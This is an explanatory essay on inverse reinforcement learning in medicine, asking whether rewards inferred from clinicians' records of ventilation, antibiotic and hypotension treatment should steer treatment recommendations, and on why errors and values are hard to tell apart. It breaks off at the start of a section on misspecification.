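# Whether rewards inferred from clinicians should steer treatment recommendations

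## How a reward is inferred from treatment records

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that infer from a record of someone's decisions a goal that would explain them. IRL expresses the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions so that higher totals mean more success at the goal. In medicine, clinicians make the decisions, and the record is the hospital's electronic chart of vital signs, laboratory results and treatments. Some researchers use the inferred reward only to describe what clinicians seem to be aiming for. Others want to compute treatment recommendations from it, and whether that is wise depends a good deal on what the inference can recover.

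Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its name from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which action to take in each situation by maximising a score that its designers supply. A hospital chart has no built-in score like a video game's. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) used IRL in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* because clinicians can list what matters when they take a patient off a ventilator, but they seldom state how much of one thing they would trade for another.

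### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

When a patient in intensive care has spent two days sedated on a mechanical ventilator, clinicians must repeatedly decide whether to remove the breathing tube and how much sedative to give. If they remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back, but waiting too long raises costs and the risk of complications. Each decision also affects the patient's condition at the next one.

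Computer scientists model such a course of care as a Markov decision process, and Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, translate its parts into clinical terms. The *state* is the patient's condition at a given moment, including age, heart rate and oxygen level. The *action* is the treatment. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the treatment; Liu and colleagues liken it to the patient's own biology. The *reward* is a score for what happens at each step, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing the treatment in each state. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything in the patient's history that still matters.

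To illustrate planning in this model with invented numbers, suppose each extra day on the ventilator scores −1 and a failed removal of the tube scores −10. The risk of failure is 20% today and 5% tomorrow. Removing the tube today has an expected total of −2. Waiting until tomorrow adds a day (−1) and a 5% chance of −10, for an expected total of −1.5, so waiting is better. This expected total is usually written Q(s, a), the sum of rewards to expect from giving treatment a in state s and choosing well from then on. Most models also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, so that a benefit next week counts for less than the same benefit today.

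### Running the calculation backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from decisions, the reverse of planning, which derives decisions from a reward. Suppose an observer sees the clinician wait and wants to find x, the penalty the clinician attaches to a failed removal. The observer knows the two risks and assumes the clinician knew them too. Waiting is better than acting when 0.2x is larger than 1 + 0.05x, which means x is above about 6.7. The observer can therefore infer that this clinician treats a failed removal as worse than roughly a week on the ventilator, but not how much worse, because the clinician would wait whether x were 7 or 70.

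Many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls degeneracy. In the extreme case, described in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), a reward that scores everything equally makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any record.

Real charts add another difficulty, which is that clinicians do different things for patients who look alike on paper. If one treatment is strictly best under some reward, a perfect chooser would give it every time. Most current methods therefore assume that people choose noisily, and that the better an option is, the more often they pick it:

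P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the available treatments gives probabilities. The number β measures how consistently the clinician chooses the highest-scoring treatment. At β = 0 every treatment is equally likely, and as β grows the clinician almost always chooses the best one. The rule allows for mistakes, but large ones are less likely than small ones. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this parameter, written there as α, as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Their method combines the rule with a prior distribution over rewards and returns a range of plausible rewards instead of a single answer.

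Researchers use the rule as much for convenience as because evidence supports it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a chooser of this kind "Boltzmann-rational" in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and concede that human demonstrators rarely fit the description exactly. In a hospital, the "noise" has to account for slips, disagreements between colleagues, and whatever someone noticed at the bedside but never recorded.

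### What a 73% treatment rate reveals

Suppose clinicians treat 73% of a group of similar patients and wait with the remaining 27%. To keep things simple, let the choice have no later consequences, so that Q is just the immediate reward. Dividing the probability of treating by the probability of waiting gives

0.73 / 0.27 = exp(β × difference in reward)

The left side is about 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1, so β times the reward difference is about 1. The records determine only this product. A reward difference of 1 with β = 1 fits them as well as a difference of 0.5 with β = 2. In the first case, clinicians see twice as large an advantage in treating but act on it less reliably. Data from ten thousand more patients would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between the two cases.

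Analysts usually fix the noise scale by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), for instance, sets it to one and folds it into the reward. Treating ranks above the alternative whatever scale is chosen, as long as β is positive. A negative β would mean that clinicians favour the option they value less, and the ranking would reverse. The scale does matter when the reward is compared with something measured separately. Suppose a newly discovered side effect lowers the value of treating by 0.7 on the same scale. Treating is still worthwhile if the inferred difference in reward between the two options is 1, but not if it is 0.5.

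### Many rewards for one record

Fixing β does not remove the ambiguity when decisions have consequences down the line. Cao and colleagues prove that one can pick any function v, assigning any number whatever to each state, and find a reward that produces exactly the observed policy:

reward(s, a) = (1/β) log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

The extra terms add v(s) for the patient's present state and subtract the discounted value of v at the next state. Over a long stay, these terms cancel except for the value of the starting state, which no treatment can change. Counting unknowns also shows that the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. With 100 states and 8 treatments, a reward consists of 800 numbers, but the policy supplies only 700 independent ones because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 100 numbers free, one value of v for each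 state.

How much the ambiguity in an inferred reward matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues show that it is mostly harmless if the aim is to compute the best policy for the environment that produced the data, because the rewards that fit the data have the same best policy there. This is no longer guaranteed if the environment changes. For rewards that depend on the state a treatment leads to, they prove that the data can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever treatments now have different effects. A hospital with a different mix of patients could be in that position. Cao and colleagues offer a partial remedy by showing that behaviour recorded in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, provided the goal stayed the same. It is hard to think of hospital records that clearly meet that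 condition.

### Copying the treatment instead

Behavioural cloning is a simpler approach that skips the reward and copies recorded treatment choices directly. It trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to predict the treatment from the patient's state. Its weakness, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains, is that the training ignores the sequence of decisions. A small error leads to a state that clinicians' own decisions would rarely have produced, and because the classifier has seen few examples of such states, it can then make larger errors. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that cloning takes less computation, while IRL can generalise better to new situations but usually needs a model of the environment or the chance to act in it. Ramachandran and Amir similarly argue that one can compute a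 new policy from the reward when circumstances change, whereas a copied policy stays the same.

The methods differ less than this suggests. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the logarithm of the cloned choice probability is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. In the 73% example, that reward is about −0.31 for treating and −1.31 for waiting, again a difference of 1. Anyone who has cloned the policy therefore already has a reward that fits. An inferred reward can carry more information than the clone only through restrictions that the analyst places on its form.

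### A ventilator study

Yu and colleagues applied such restrictions to MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital's critical care units. They began with 8,860 adult admissions involving a ventilator, then dropped patients ventilated for less than 24 hours and those whom the hospital did not successfully discharge, which removed the deaths. From the rest, they took 707 admissions in which clinicians used the sedative propofol, 566 for training and 141 for testing. They interpolated the measurements to ten-minute steps. The state had thirteen features, and the eight actions paired ventilator on or off with four levels of sedation.

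The researchers adapted the reward formula from earlier work, guided by clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. The reward is a weighted sum of seven components, and IRL was used only to find the weights, C1 to C7, which each lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A standard algorithm that matches average features of expert behaviour failed to converge, so the researchers switched to Ramachandran and Amir's approach. The program proposes a set of weights, estimates Q under them, and uses the noisy-choice rule to compute how probable the clinicians' recorded actions would be. It then moves to neighbouring weights, favouring those that make the recorded actions more probable.

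| Weight | What it scores | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Vital signs within a safe range | 0.26 |
| C2 | Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| C3 | Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Remaining off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C5 | Being off it while oxygen criteria are unmet (penalty) | 0.08 |
| C6 | Further time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | Going back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

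From the weights they inferred, Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to limiting time on the ventilator. To test the weights, they computed a policy from them and found that it chose the same treatment as the clinicians 53.9% of the time in the test admissions. A policy that weighted all seven components of the reward equally matched the clinicians 53.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues were surprised that such different weights performed so similarly, and they report no margin of error for the gap of 0.4 percentage points. Weights do make some difference, since three policies with random weights agreed with clinicians only 14% to 24% of the time. But the test gives almost no reason to prefer the inferred weights to equal ones, and so little reason to read them as the doctors' priorities.

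Other details weaken that reading further. Nearly all the disagreement was over sedation, where the inferred-reward policy matched 54.2% of choices. It matched 99.7% of ventilator choices, but a ventilator's status seldom changes within ten minutes, so a rule of leaving it alone would probably score about as well. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians attend more to heart rate and breathing rate than to oxygen criteria. Yet the equal-weight policy ranked the same features at the top (age, heart rate and breathing rate), so that finding does not depend on the inferred weights. The text also presents C6, the largest weight, as a cost of staying on the ventilator, while the printed formula adds it as a bonus. This may be a misprint, but if the formula is correct, the weight means the opposite of the paper's interpretation.

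The inferred-reward policy agreed with clinicians most often where care had gone worst. For sedation, it matched 63.4% of choices for patients intubated more than once, compared with 44.5% for those whose first attempt at breathing unaided succeeded. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because expert goals are harder to infer. Whatever the reason, a high match with recorded treatment is not evidence that the treatment was good.

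### Why the records hide mistakes

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) applied conventional IRL to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and it still matched only about 63% of clinicians' choices among four options. They argue that some of the mismatch may arise because the chart lacks information the clinicians used. In their illustration, doctors correctly give Treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL would then assign B a higher reward and count a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. A system that maximised this reward would give B to every patient, including those it harms.

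Inferring a reward from treatment records is a form of offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of past records and cannot test alternatives by trying new treatments. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Clinicians always treat it aggressively, so the records don't show what happens without treatment, and programs tend to overestimate the value of actions missing from their data. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that estimates of how a new policy would perform also become less reliable the further it departs from recorded practice.

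A statistically strong result from a large dataset can still be misleading. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained a policy for prescribing clot-preventing drugs on the records of 44,894 stroke patients, and one standard evaluation showed an improvement over physicians with a p-value of 0.0002. The reward in that evaluation partly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. When Rhee removed the part of the reward that could be predicted from their initial condition, the estimated gain fell by three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

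## From describing clinicians' goals to prescribing treatment

If hospital records had none of these faults and an inferred reward captured exactly what clinicians were trying to achieve, a hospital could use the reward to explain its clinicians' decisions. Before using it to choose treatments, the hospital would need further reasons to think that the goal is the right one and that a system maximising it would give better care. Decision analysis, the study of how people choose and how they could choose better, has terms for distinguishing these issues.

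### Description, ideals and advice

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, distinguish three ways to analyze decisions. Descriptive analysis covers how people actually decide, normative analysis covers how an ideally rational person would decide, and prescriptive analysis covers how to help real people, who make mistakes and can't always make up their minds, choose better. A good descriptive model matches observed choices, a good normative model is an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a good prescriptive model leads people to better decisions. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Normative analysis also needs values as an input. Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, defines it as identifying the best course of action given the decision maker's values.

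Bell and colleagues illustrate the distinction with an experiment in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians imagined having lung cancer. Of every 100 people who have treatment A, 90 live through it and 38 are alive after five years. All 100 live through treatment B, but only 26 are alive after five years. When participants read these figures as survival rates, 37% preferred B, compared with 61% when they read them as death rates. A descriptive model has to reproduce that shift, while most normative theories do not allow for it. A prescriptive analyst has to decide how to present the figures, knowing that the wording will affect the choice.

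Applied to these choices, IRL would infer a higher reward for living five years from people who read survival rates than from people who read death rates, although the two groups differed only in what they had read. Bell and colleagues doubt that past behaviour can usually reveal a person's underlying utilities (the values a person attaches to outcomes). They think people construct their utilities by comparing simple hypothetical cases and correcting their own inconsistencies, rather than already having a complete set for an analyst to uncover. If so, an inferred reward can still summarise behaviour, but it may not correspond to any settled aim.

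An inferred reward can be used descriptively, to explain, compare or audit what clinicians do, or prescriptively, to choose or rank the treatments that a system recommends. The prescriptive use is also called steering.

### Fixing a standard and measuring departures from it

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, build the distinction into the mathematics. They start from a planner, a procedure that turns a set of parameters into behaviour. The parameters can include a reward, beliefs about how reliable a test is, and limits on how much information the decision maker can process. The investigator then splits the parameters in two. Normative parameters stay fixed at values the investigator chooses as a standard, and an "inverse planner" estimates the descriptive parameters from the record:

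(observed behaviour, normative parameters) → descriptive parameters

Ordinary IRL treats the reward as the descriptive parameter and assumes the clinician plans perfectly, or nearly so. Jarrett and colleagues also do the reverse, fixing the reward at what an investigator thinks it should be and estimating how clinicians depart from it. In their example, they measure how consistently clinicians pick the better option, how far they overrate or underrate the evidence, and how readily they change their beliefs.

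Jarrett and colleagues simulated doctors who can either order another test, which loses 1 point, or stop and give a diagnosis, which earns 10 points if correct and loses 36 if wrong. Tests are right 70% of the time, and half the patients are ill. An unbiased doctor waits for three positive results before declaring a patient ill, when the probability of illness is about 93%. Two biased doctors both stop after two positive results, at about 84%. One overreacts to each result, while the other reads the results correctly but settles for too little evidence.

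The researchers applied ordinary IRL to both sets of decisions. For the doctor who overreacts, it estimated that a wrong diagnosis was 2.70 times as bad as a correct one was good. For the other doctor, the estimate was 2.60. The true figure was 3.6. Each estimate had a margin of about 0.3, so the results did not distinguish the two biases, and they understated both doctors' concern about misdiagnosis. A system that maximised either inferred reward would give misdiagnosis too little weight. Jarrett and colleagues' own method did distinguish the two doctors when the reward was fixed at the true values.

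That success depends on having a standard to hold fixed. Jarrett and colleagues think an investigator can often supply one, such as the average costs and benefits of right and wrong diagnoses. In the ventilator study, by contrast, Yu and colleagues turned to IRL because clinicians seldom state their trade-offs. Jarrett and colleagues also claim only to learn an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour from the data, not how clinicians actually think.

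Even so, a description of clinicians' goals can include a judgement of the clinicians. Jarrett and colleagues applied their method to decisions about ordering brain scans for 1,737 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. They estimated an optimism parameter of 3.86 for all patients, but 920.70 for women and 2,265.30 for patients over 75. On their scale, a large positive value means nearly neutral beliefs, and pessimism requires a negative one. They accordingly describe clinicians as less optimistic about these patients, which they say agrees with medical knowledge. Yet van der Schaar, in *Quantitative Epistemology*, a lecture on the same research, calls clinicians "overly pessimistic" about patients at risk. The estimates don't support "pessimistic", and "overly" is a criticism that needs a separate argument.

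Something similar happens when researchers use consensus as the standard. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes IRL research that identifies suboptimal decisions by comparing individual clinicians with the aggregate. This comparison can show that a decision departs from the majority, but calling the decision suboptimal assumes that the majority is right.

### What two clinical studies wanted a reward for

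Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, explain treatment by what a doctor could expect to happen under each option. Their method predicts the patient's next measurements with and without a treatment, and then infers how much weight the doctor's choices give to each measurement. For a cancer patient, the reward might be

reward = w₁ × (expected tumour volume) + w₂ × (expected side effects)

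where both weights are negative because less is better. To take invented numbers, suppose treatment lowers tumour volume by 0.2 and raises side effects by 0.1, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A doctor with weights of −0.7 and −0.3 gains 0.14 and loses 0.03, and so treats. With the weights swapped, the doctor gains 0.06 and loses 0.07, and so holds back. The ratio of the weights thus describes how aggressively a doctor treats.

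In a simulation with known weights, the method recovered a preference for gentler treatment. This check is impossible with real records because nobody knows the true weights. Bica and colleagues then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Their model matched 83.4% of the doctors' choices and gave the most weight to lowering temperature, followed by white blood cell count. As the researchers point out, both are signs of possible infection and common reasons for prescribing antibiotics.

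That description is sensible, but it would be a poor basis for recommending treatment. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat an infection, and a falling temperature is a sign that the drugs are working. If a system could choose from a wider range of drugs, a reward for lowering temperature would favour one that reduces fever without treating the infection. Bica and colleagues don't propose such a system. They say they aim to describe how experts effectively behave, so that hospitals can audit decisions and find variation in practice. They also suggest that inferred rewards could help update clinical guidelines when combined with patient outcomes.

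Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* has a more practical aim. They studied 16,502 intensive-care patients and the two main treatments for low blood pressure: fluids, and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise it. Because intensive-care doctors had said they think of measurements as acceptable or concerning, not as points on a continuous scale, the researchers divided five measurements (blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate) into three ranges each and gave a reward to each of the 243 combinations. The resulting policy matched 64% of clinicians' actions. A policy based on a less readable version of the reward matched 71%, and one that simply imitated the clinicians matched 74%.

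A practising intensivist who reviewed the readable reward agreed with its extremes, which favoured high blood pressure and good urine output. He disagreed with parts of the middle, where the reward sometimes penalised creatinine levels over blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. When the researchers reran the program, the extremes stayed the same but the order of the middle values changed. The reward is therefore least dependable for patients who are neither clearly well nor clearly in danger, the cases where a clinician might most want advice. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez offer the reward for introspection and as a starting point for designing systems that assist clinicians, with experts checking it first.

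The mathematical form researchers choose for the reward can also change the description of clinicians' goals. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) point out that a weighted sum like Bica and colleagues' can only treat more of something as better or worse, so it can't express the goal of keeping body temperature between 36 and 38 degrees. They simulated sepsis treatment with a true reward that included goals of this kind. A policy learned by Bica and colleagues' method scored −7.6, while the simulated expert and Chang and colleagues' more flexible model both scored about −0.9. The simulation favoured the flexible model, which could represent the true reward. But the weighted sum also often contradicted clinical guidelines on real records of low blood pressure, so it would have been a mistake to read its weights as the clinicians'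 priorities.

### The argument for steering

None of these studies shows that a system should choose treatments by maximising an inferred reward. An argument for that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The inferred reward captures what clinicians aimed at, free of their mistakes.
2. What clinicians aimed at is what treatment ought to aim at.
3. Pursuing that reward more consistently than clinicians do gives patients better care.
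4. No available alternative source of reward does better.

Each premise is necessary. If the reward reflects clinicians' mistakes, a system that optimizes it will repeat them, just as it would repeat the simulated doctors' mistake of stopping testing too early. Random errors tend to average out over many records, but a systematic error recurs in the same kind of case, so it looks just like a preference.

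Suppose the inferred reward matches clinicians' goals perfectly, and clinicians order some scans mainly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The reward would then include avoiding lawsuits, and a system that pursued this goal more reliably than clinicians do would order more unnecessary scans.

Maximising a reward can lead to worse care even when the reward is accurate and reflects the right goals. In the earlier example, clinicians treat 73% of a group of similar patients. The inferred reward is higher for treating, so the system would treat everyone. The records look the same whether the other 27% went untreated because of slips or because of something clinicians saw at the bedside and never recorded. Treating everyone would give 27 patients in every 100 better care in the first case and the wrong treatment in the second.

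Finally, using inferred rewards to steer treatment might improve on present care and still be the wrong choice. If a reward built from patient outcomes or from clinicians' explicit judgements would do more good, a hospital should use that instead.

It is hard to infer a reward that is free of clinicians' mistakes and also leaves much room to improve on their decisions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) lists the need to outperform humans among the reasons for learning a reward instead of copying a policy, but the usual inference method relies on the assumption that people already choose well. A system has little to add when clinicians are close to optimal, and that assumption may be false when they are far from it. Steering treatment with an inferred reward is therefore most promising where clinicians make many errors but not systematic ones,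 so that the errors cancel out.

### Why a perfect description is not enough

Unlike the other premises, the claim that treatment ought to aim at what clinicians aim at can't be established by any amount of evidence about clinicians' behaviour. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) explain in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that a valid argument can't draw a grounded conclusion about what ought to happen from premises that only report what does happen. The fact that few people tell the truth doesn't imply that lying is ethical. Likewise, if clinicians act as if a failed removal of the breathing tube were ten times as bad as another day on the ventilator, it doesn't follow that it is.

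*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that more behavioural data can't help, because the same recorded choice may express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. This conflates two problems. Researchers can often tell a whim from a commitment by collecting other evidence, such as by asking the person, but they can't learn that way whether the commitment is a good one.

One way to get from clinicians' goals to treatment recommendations is to add a premise about values. Kim and colleagues consider the obvious candidate, that machines ought to have our values. They accept that it makes the argument valid, but they reject it because most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too, and because people don't want all the values they observe in others. These objections are weaker in medicine, where the premise concerns trained professionals doing a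 job with a widely shared purpose. It may well be true that machines should share most of clinicians' goals, but someone has to defend that as a claim about good treatment.

Outcome-defined rewards, which designers write from recorded results such as survival, depend on value judgements just as inferred rewards do. A designer who rewards survival at 90 days assumes that survival is what matters, and no dataset proves that. But the designer's choice is explicit, so others can dispute it, whereas an inferred reward can be mistaken for a finding.

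### What steering has in its favour

The best reason to let inferred rewards steer treatment is that clinicians know more about good treatment than anyone can write down. In an example from Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, an intensivist who is asked about the purpose of a vasopressor might say that it raises blood pressure, without mentioning the effort to keep the dose low because too much of the drug can itself cause shock. People omit goals that seem too obvious to mention, and a program that optimises an incomplete list may learn something dangerous. Clinicians weigh the omitted goals whenever they choose a dose, so their decisions contain information that is missing from their explanations. A record of who survived also lacks this information, because it doesn't show what patients endured during treatment.

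Effective rewards for clinical use are hard to write by hand. *medR* (2026) observes that there are no guidelines for designing them, that the aims of treatment are often implicit and complicated, and that small changes in the weights can greatly change the resulting policy. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, gives the example of a reward that favors early discharge over safety, and offers IRL as a remedy. Bad rewards are especially dangerous in offline learning because the policy then depends heavily on the reward, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains.

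Using inferred rewards to steer treatment also builds in some caution. In the simple case of the 73%, it recommends the treatment that clinicians already give most often, so the records contain many examples of its results. A reward written from outcomes isn't tied to practice in this way, and may favour a treatment that looks good only because few patients have received it. An inferred reward is also easier to question than a copied policy. Chang and colleagues argue that copying yields rules, such as giving vasopressors when blood pressure is low, while IRL yields the reason for them, such as keeping pressure above 65. A clinician can check that reason, and it may still hold in a hospital with different treatments.

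*Learning from Disagreement* takes the idea further by treating the clinician as teacher and the AI as student. When clinicians override a recommendation, the system learns from the override, so its recommendations come to reflect their judgement and overrides become rarer. This approach respects what clinicians know, but overrides would also become rarer if the system learned mistakes that clinicians share, or if clinicians grew tired of objecting. Fewer overrides therefore don't show that care has improved.

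These are good reasons to consult clinicians' decisions, but they are weaker reasons to steer treatment by inferred rewards than they first appear. An inferred reward can weigh only the factors its designers include. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward scores five measurements and not the dose, so it can reflect the concern that motivated their study only through the drug's effects on those measurements. A reward that also scores the treatment can include an unrecorded burden as an average penalty, but it can't identify which patients would bear more of it. Sensitivity to weights is a problem for both inferred and hand-written rewards. In the ventilator study, the inferred weights matched clinicians' choices hardly better than equal weights did.

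Staying close to practice also conflicts with improving on it. A system that recommends only common treatments is fairly safe, but it can do little more than make care uniform. A system that uses the reward to plan for new drugs or different patients could achieve more, but the records would no longer support its recommendations. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* takes a more cautious view, treating a reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying objective. On that view, designers can weigh an inferred reward against other evidence about what treatment should aim at.

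### Clinicians as moral exemplars

Some ethicists would defend clinicians' aims directly. In *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, Hindocha and Badea (2021) start from virtue ethics, which judges people's character more than the rules they follow or the results they achieve. They argue that rules often conflict in medicine. A doctor owes as much time as needed both to the patient in the consulting room and to everyone in the waiting room, and no formula settles how to divide that time. Medical students learn to handle such cases by watching experienced practitioners, whom they compare to Aristotle's *phronimoi*, people of practical wisdom. Because machine learning also works from examples, Hindocha and Badea conclude that a machine can become virtuous only with clinicians as its exemplars.

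If this is right, it supports the premise that treatment ought to aim at what clinicians aim at, without requiring a complete theory of good treatment. It also explains why a reward written by thoughtful people might still fail.

The difficulty is choosing the exemplars. Aristotle's wise people are exceptional, whereas a hospital database mixes the decisions of everyone who worked there. A designer could keep only the best clinicians' decisions, but would need some standard for picking them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues more generally that if trainers shield a machine from behaviour they consider unethical, its norms come from the trainers' principles and not from the behaviour it observes. Yu and colleagues applied such a standard when they dropped patients whom the hospital had not successfully discharged, so they chose which care to learn from by how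 it ended rather than by the clinicians' character.

People can often recognise good doctors without a theory of medicine, much as they recognise good pianists, and a defender can make this point in reply. But professional standing is an imperfect guide. Kim and colleagues cite research in which even professional ethicists' moral intuitions differed little from other people's. A doctor of good character can also misjudge how well a drug works. Hindocha and Badea themselves suggest that confidence in clinicians' decisions can grow through repeated success, and judging success requires looking at what happened to patients.

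Their own proposal also doesn't go as far as steering treatment. They want machine learning to support decisions as a stethoscope or CT scan does, with a clinician who interprets the output and remains in charge. They also accept that patients' values matter from the outset, because two people with the same advanced cancer may reasonably make different choices, such as more chemotherapy or comfort care. A student learning from an admired doctor can ask why the two patients received different care, but a program that has only the treatment records will treat the difference as noise unless those records include what each patient wanted.

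## Telling a clinician's error from a clinician's value

The argument for letting inferred rewards steer treatment recommendations assumes that those rewards capture what clinicians aimed at, free of their mistakes. This is hard to test because the chart entry can be the same whether a treatment reflected the clinician's aim or a mistake.

Suppose an emergency doctor sends a man home without testing him for a heart attack, although his chart suggests a high risk. She may have forgotten to order the test, which would be a random slip. She may have underestimated his risk, which would be a false belief. She may have understood the risk but given the burden of the test more weight than most doctors would, which would be a different value. Or she may have seen a reassuring heart tracing that never reached the dataset, in which case her decision looks poor only because the record is incomplete.

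A good recommendation system would remind the doctor who forgot, correct the doctor who misjudged the risk, and not interfere with the doctor who has the heart tracing. Whether it should defer to a doctor with unusual values is an ethical question.

Random slips mostly average out in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). But false beliefs, unusual values and missing information tend to recur in the same kinds of case, so all three affect the inferred reward, and we can't tell from the reward alone which of them is responsible.

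### A false belief that looks like a value

Take a clinician who is deciding whether to give a drug that improves survival but has unpleasant side effects. She believes that it raises a patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and she is indifferent between giving and withholding it when the side effects amount to one unit of burden. If w is what survival is worth to her, in units of burden, then

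w × 0.10 = 1, so w = 10

Now suppose the drug's true gain is only 2 points. An analyst who knows this, and assumes that the clinician knows it too, sees from her records that she is indifferent at one unit of burden and calculates

w × 0.02 = 1, so w = 50

The analyst concludes that the clinician values survival five times as much as she actually does. More records of the same kind would only confirm the point at which she is indifferent.

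For this drug, the inferred reward reproduces her choices perfectly, so testing it against her behaviour would not reveal the problem. A system using this reward would recommend the drug whenever the burden is below one unit. By her own values, a 2-point gain justifies a burden of only 0.2 units, so patients with a burden between 0.2 and 1 would receive a drug she would withhold if she knew the facts.

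The error also affects decisions that she gets right. Suppose a second drug has a true gain of 4 points and a burden of one unit, and she judges both correctly. The gain is worth 0.4 units to her, so she withholds the drug. The inferred reward values the same gain at 2 units, so the system would recommend the drug.

Missing information can produce the same wrong number. Suppose the first drug adds 10 points for one patient in five and nothing for the rest, an average of 2, and the clinician can tell at the bedside who will benefit. She treats only those patients, and only up to a burden of one unit. An analyst who knows only the average gain and looks at the heaviest burden the clinician accepts would again infer 50, although this time the clinician has made no mistake.

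### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst cannot infer both a clinician's reward and competence from the data without assuming something about that competence. They describe a person by a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The analyst observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

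The heart of the proof is short. Picture a fully rational clinician with reward R, who always chooses the best treatment. Then picture a perfectly perverse clinician whose reward is −R and who always chooses the worst treatment by that standard. The worst treatment under −R is the best one under R, so the two clinicians treat every patient identically. One wants to heal and succeeds, while the other wants to harm and fails every time. If −p stands for the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then

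(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This holds for any planner, including one with realistic biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if the analyst can choose the planner, since the planner could ignore the reward and follow a fixed routine. More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the analyst knows the policy and the environment perfectly. Watching people in new environments can resolve the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied, but it doesn't necessarily resolve this one.

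Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to tell a clinician's errors from her values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of each adds very little to the program, so the explanation that makes the clinician perverse is about as simple as the one that makes her rational. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd in other ways, such as that she has no goals and acts by rote, or that her only goal is to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with an informal argument, that a realistic account would take a longer program because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. The argument about minus signs doesn't depend on that conjecture and assumes only a reasonable programming language.

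Nobody thinks that doctors are perfectly perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that analysts rule this out by assuming something about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they call a normative assumption. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree on them. Jarrett and colleagues accept that some assumption is necessary but add that it need not be as strong as perfect optimality.

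The theorem is less alarming for medicine than it sounds, but it still applies. We can easily assume that doctors generally want their patients to live, but we can't infer from that why a doctor seldom tests patients without chest pain. She may be misjudging their risk, sparing them a procedure or relying on something she saw. All three explanations are compatible with good intentions, and choosing among them takes a more specific assumption or a different kind of data.

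### How far a slightly wrong assumption can lead

Any assumption about how clinicians choose will be at best roughly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when such an assumption is imperfect. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated.

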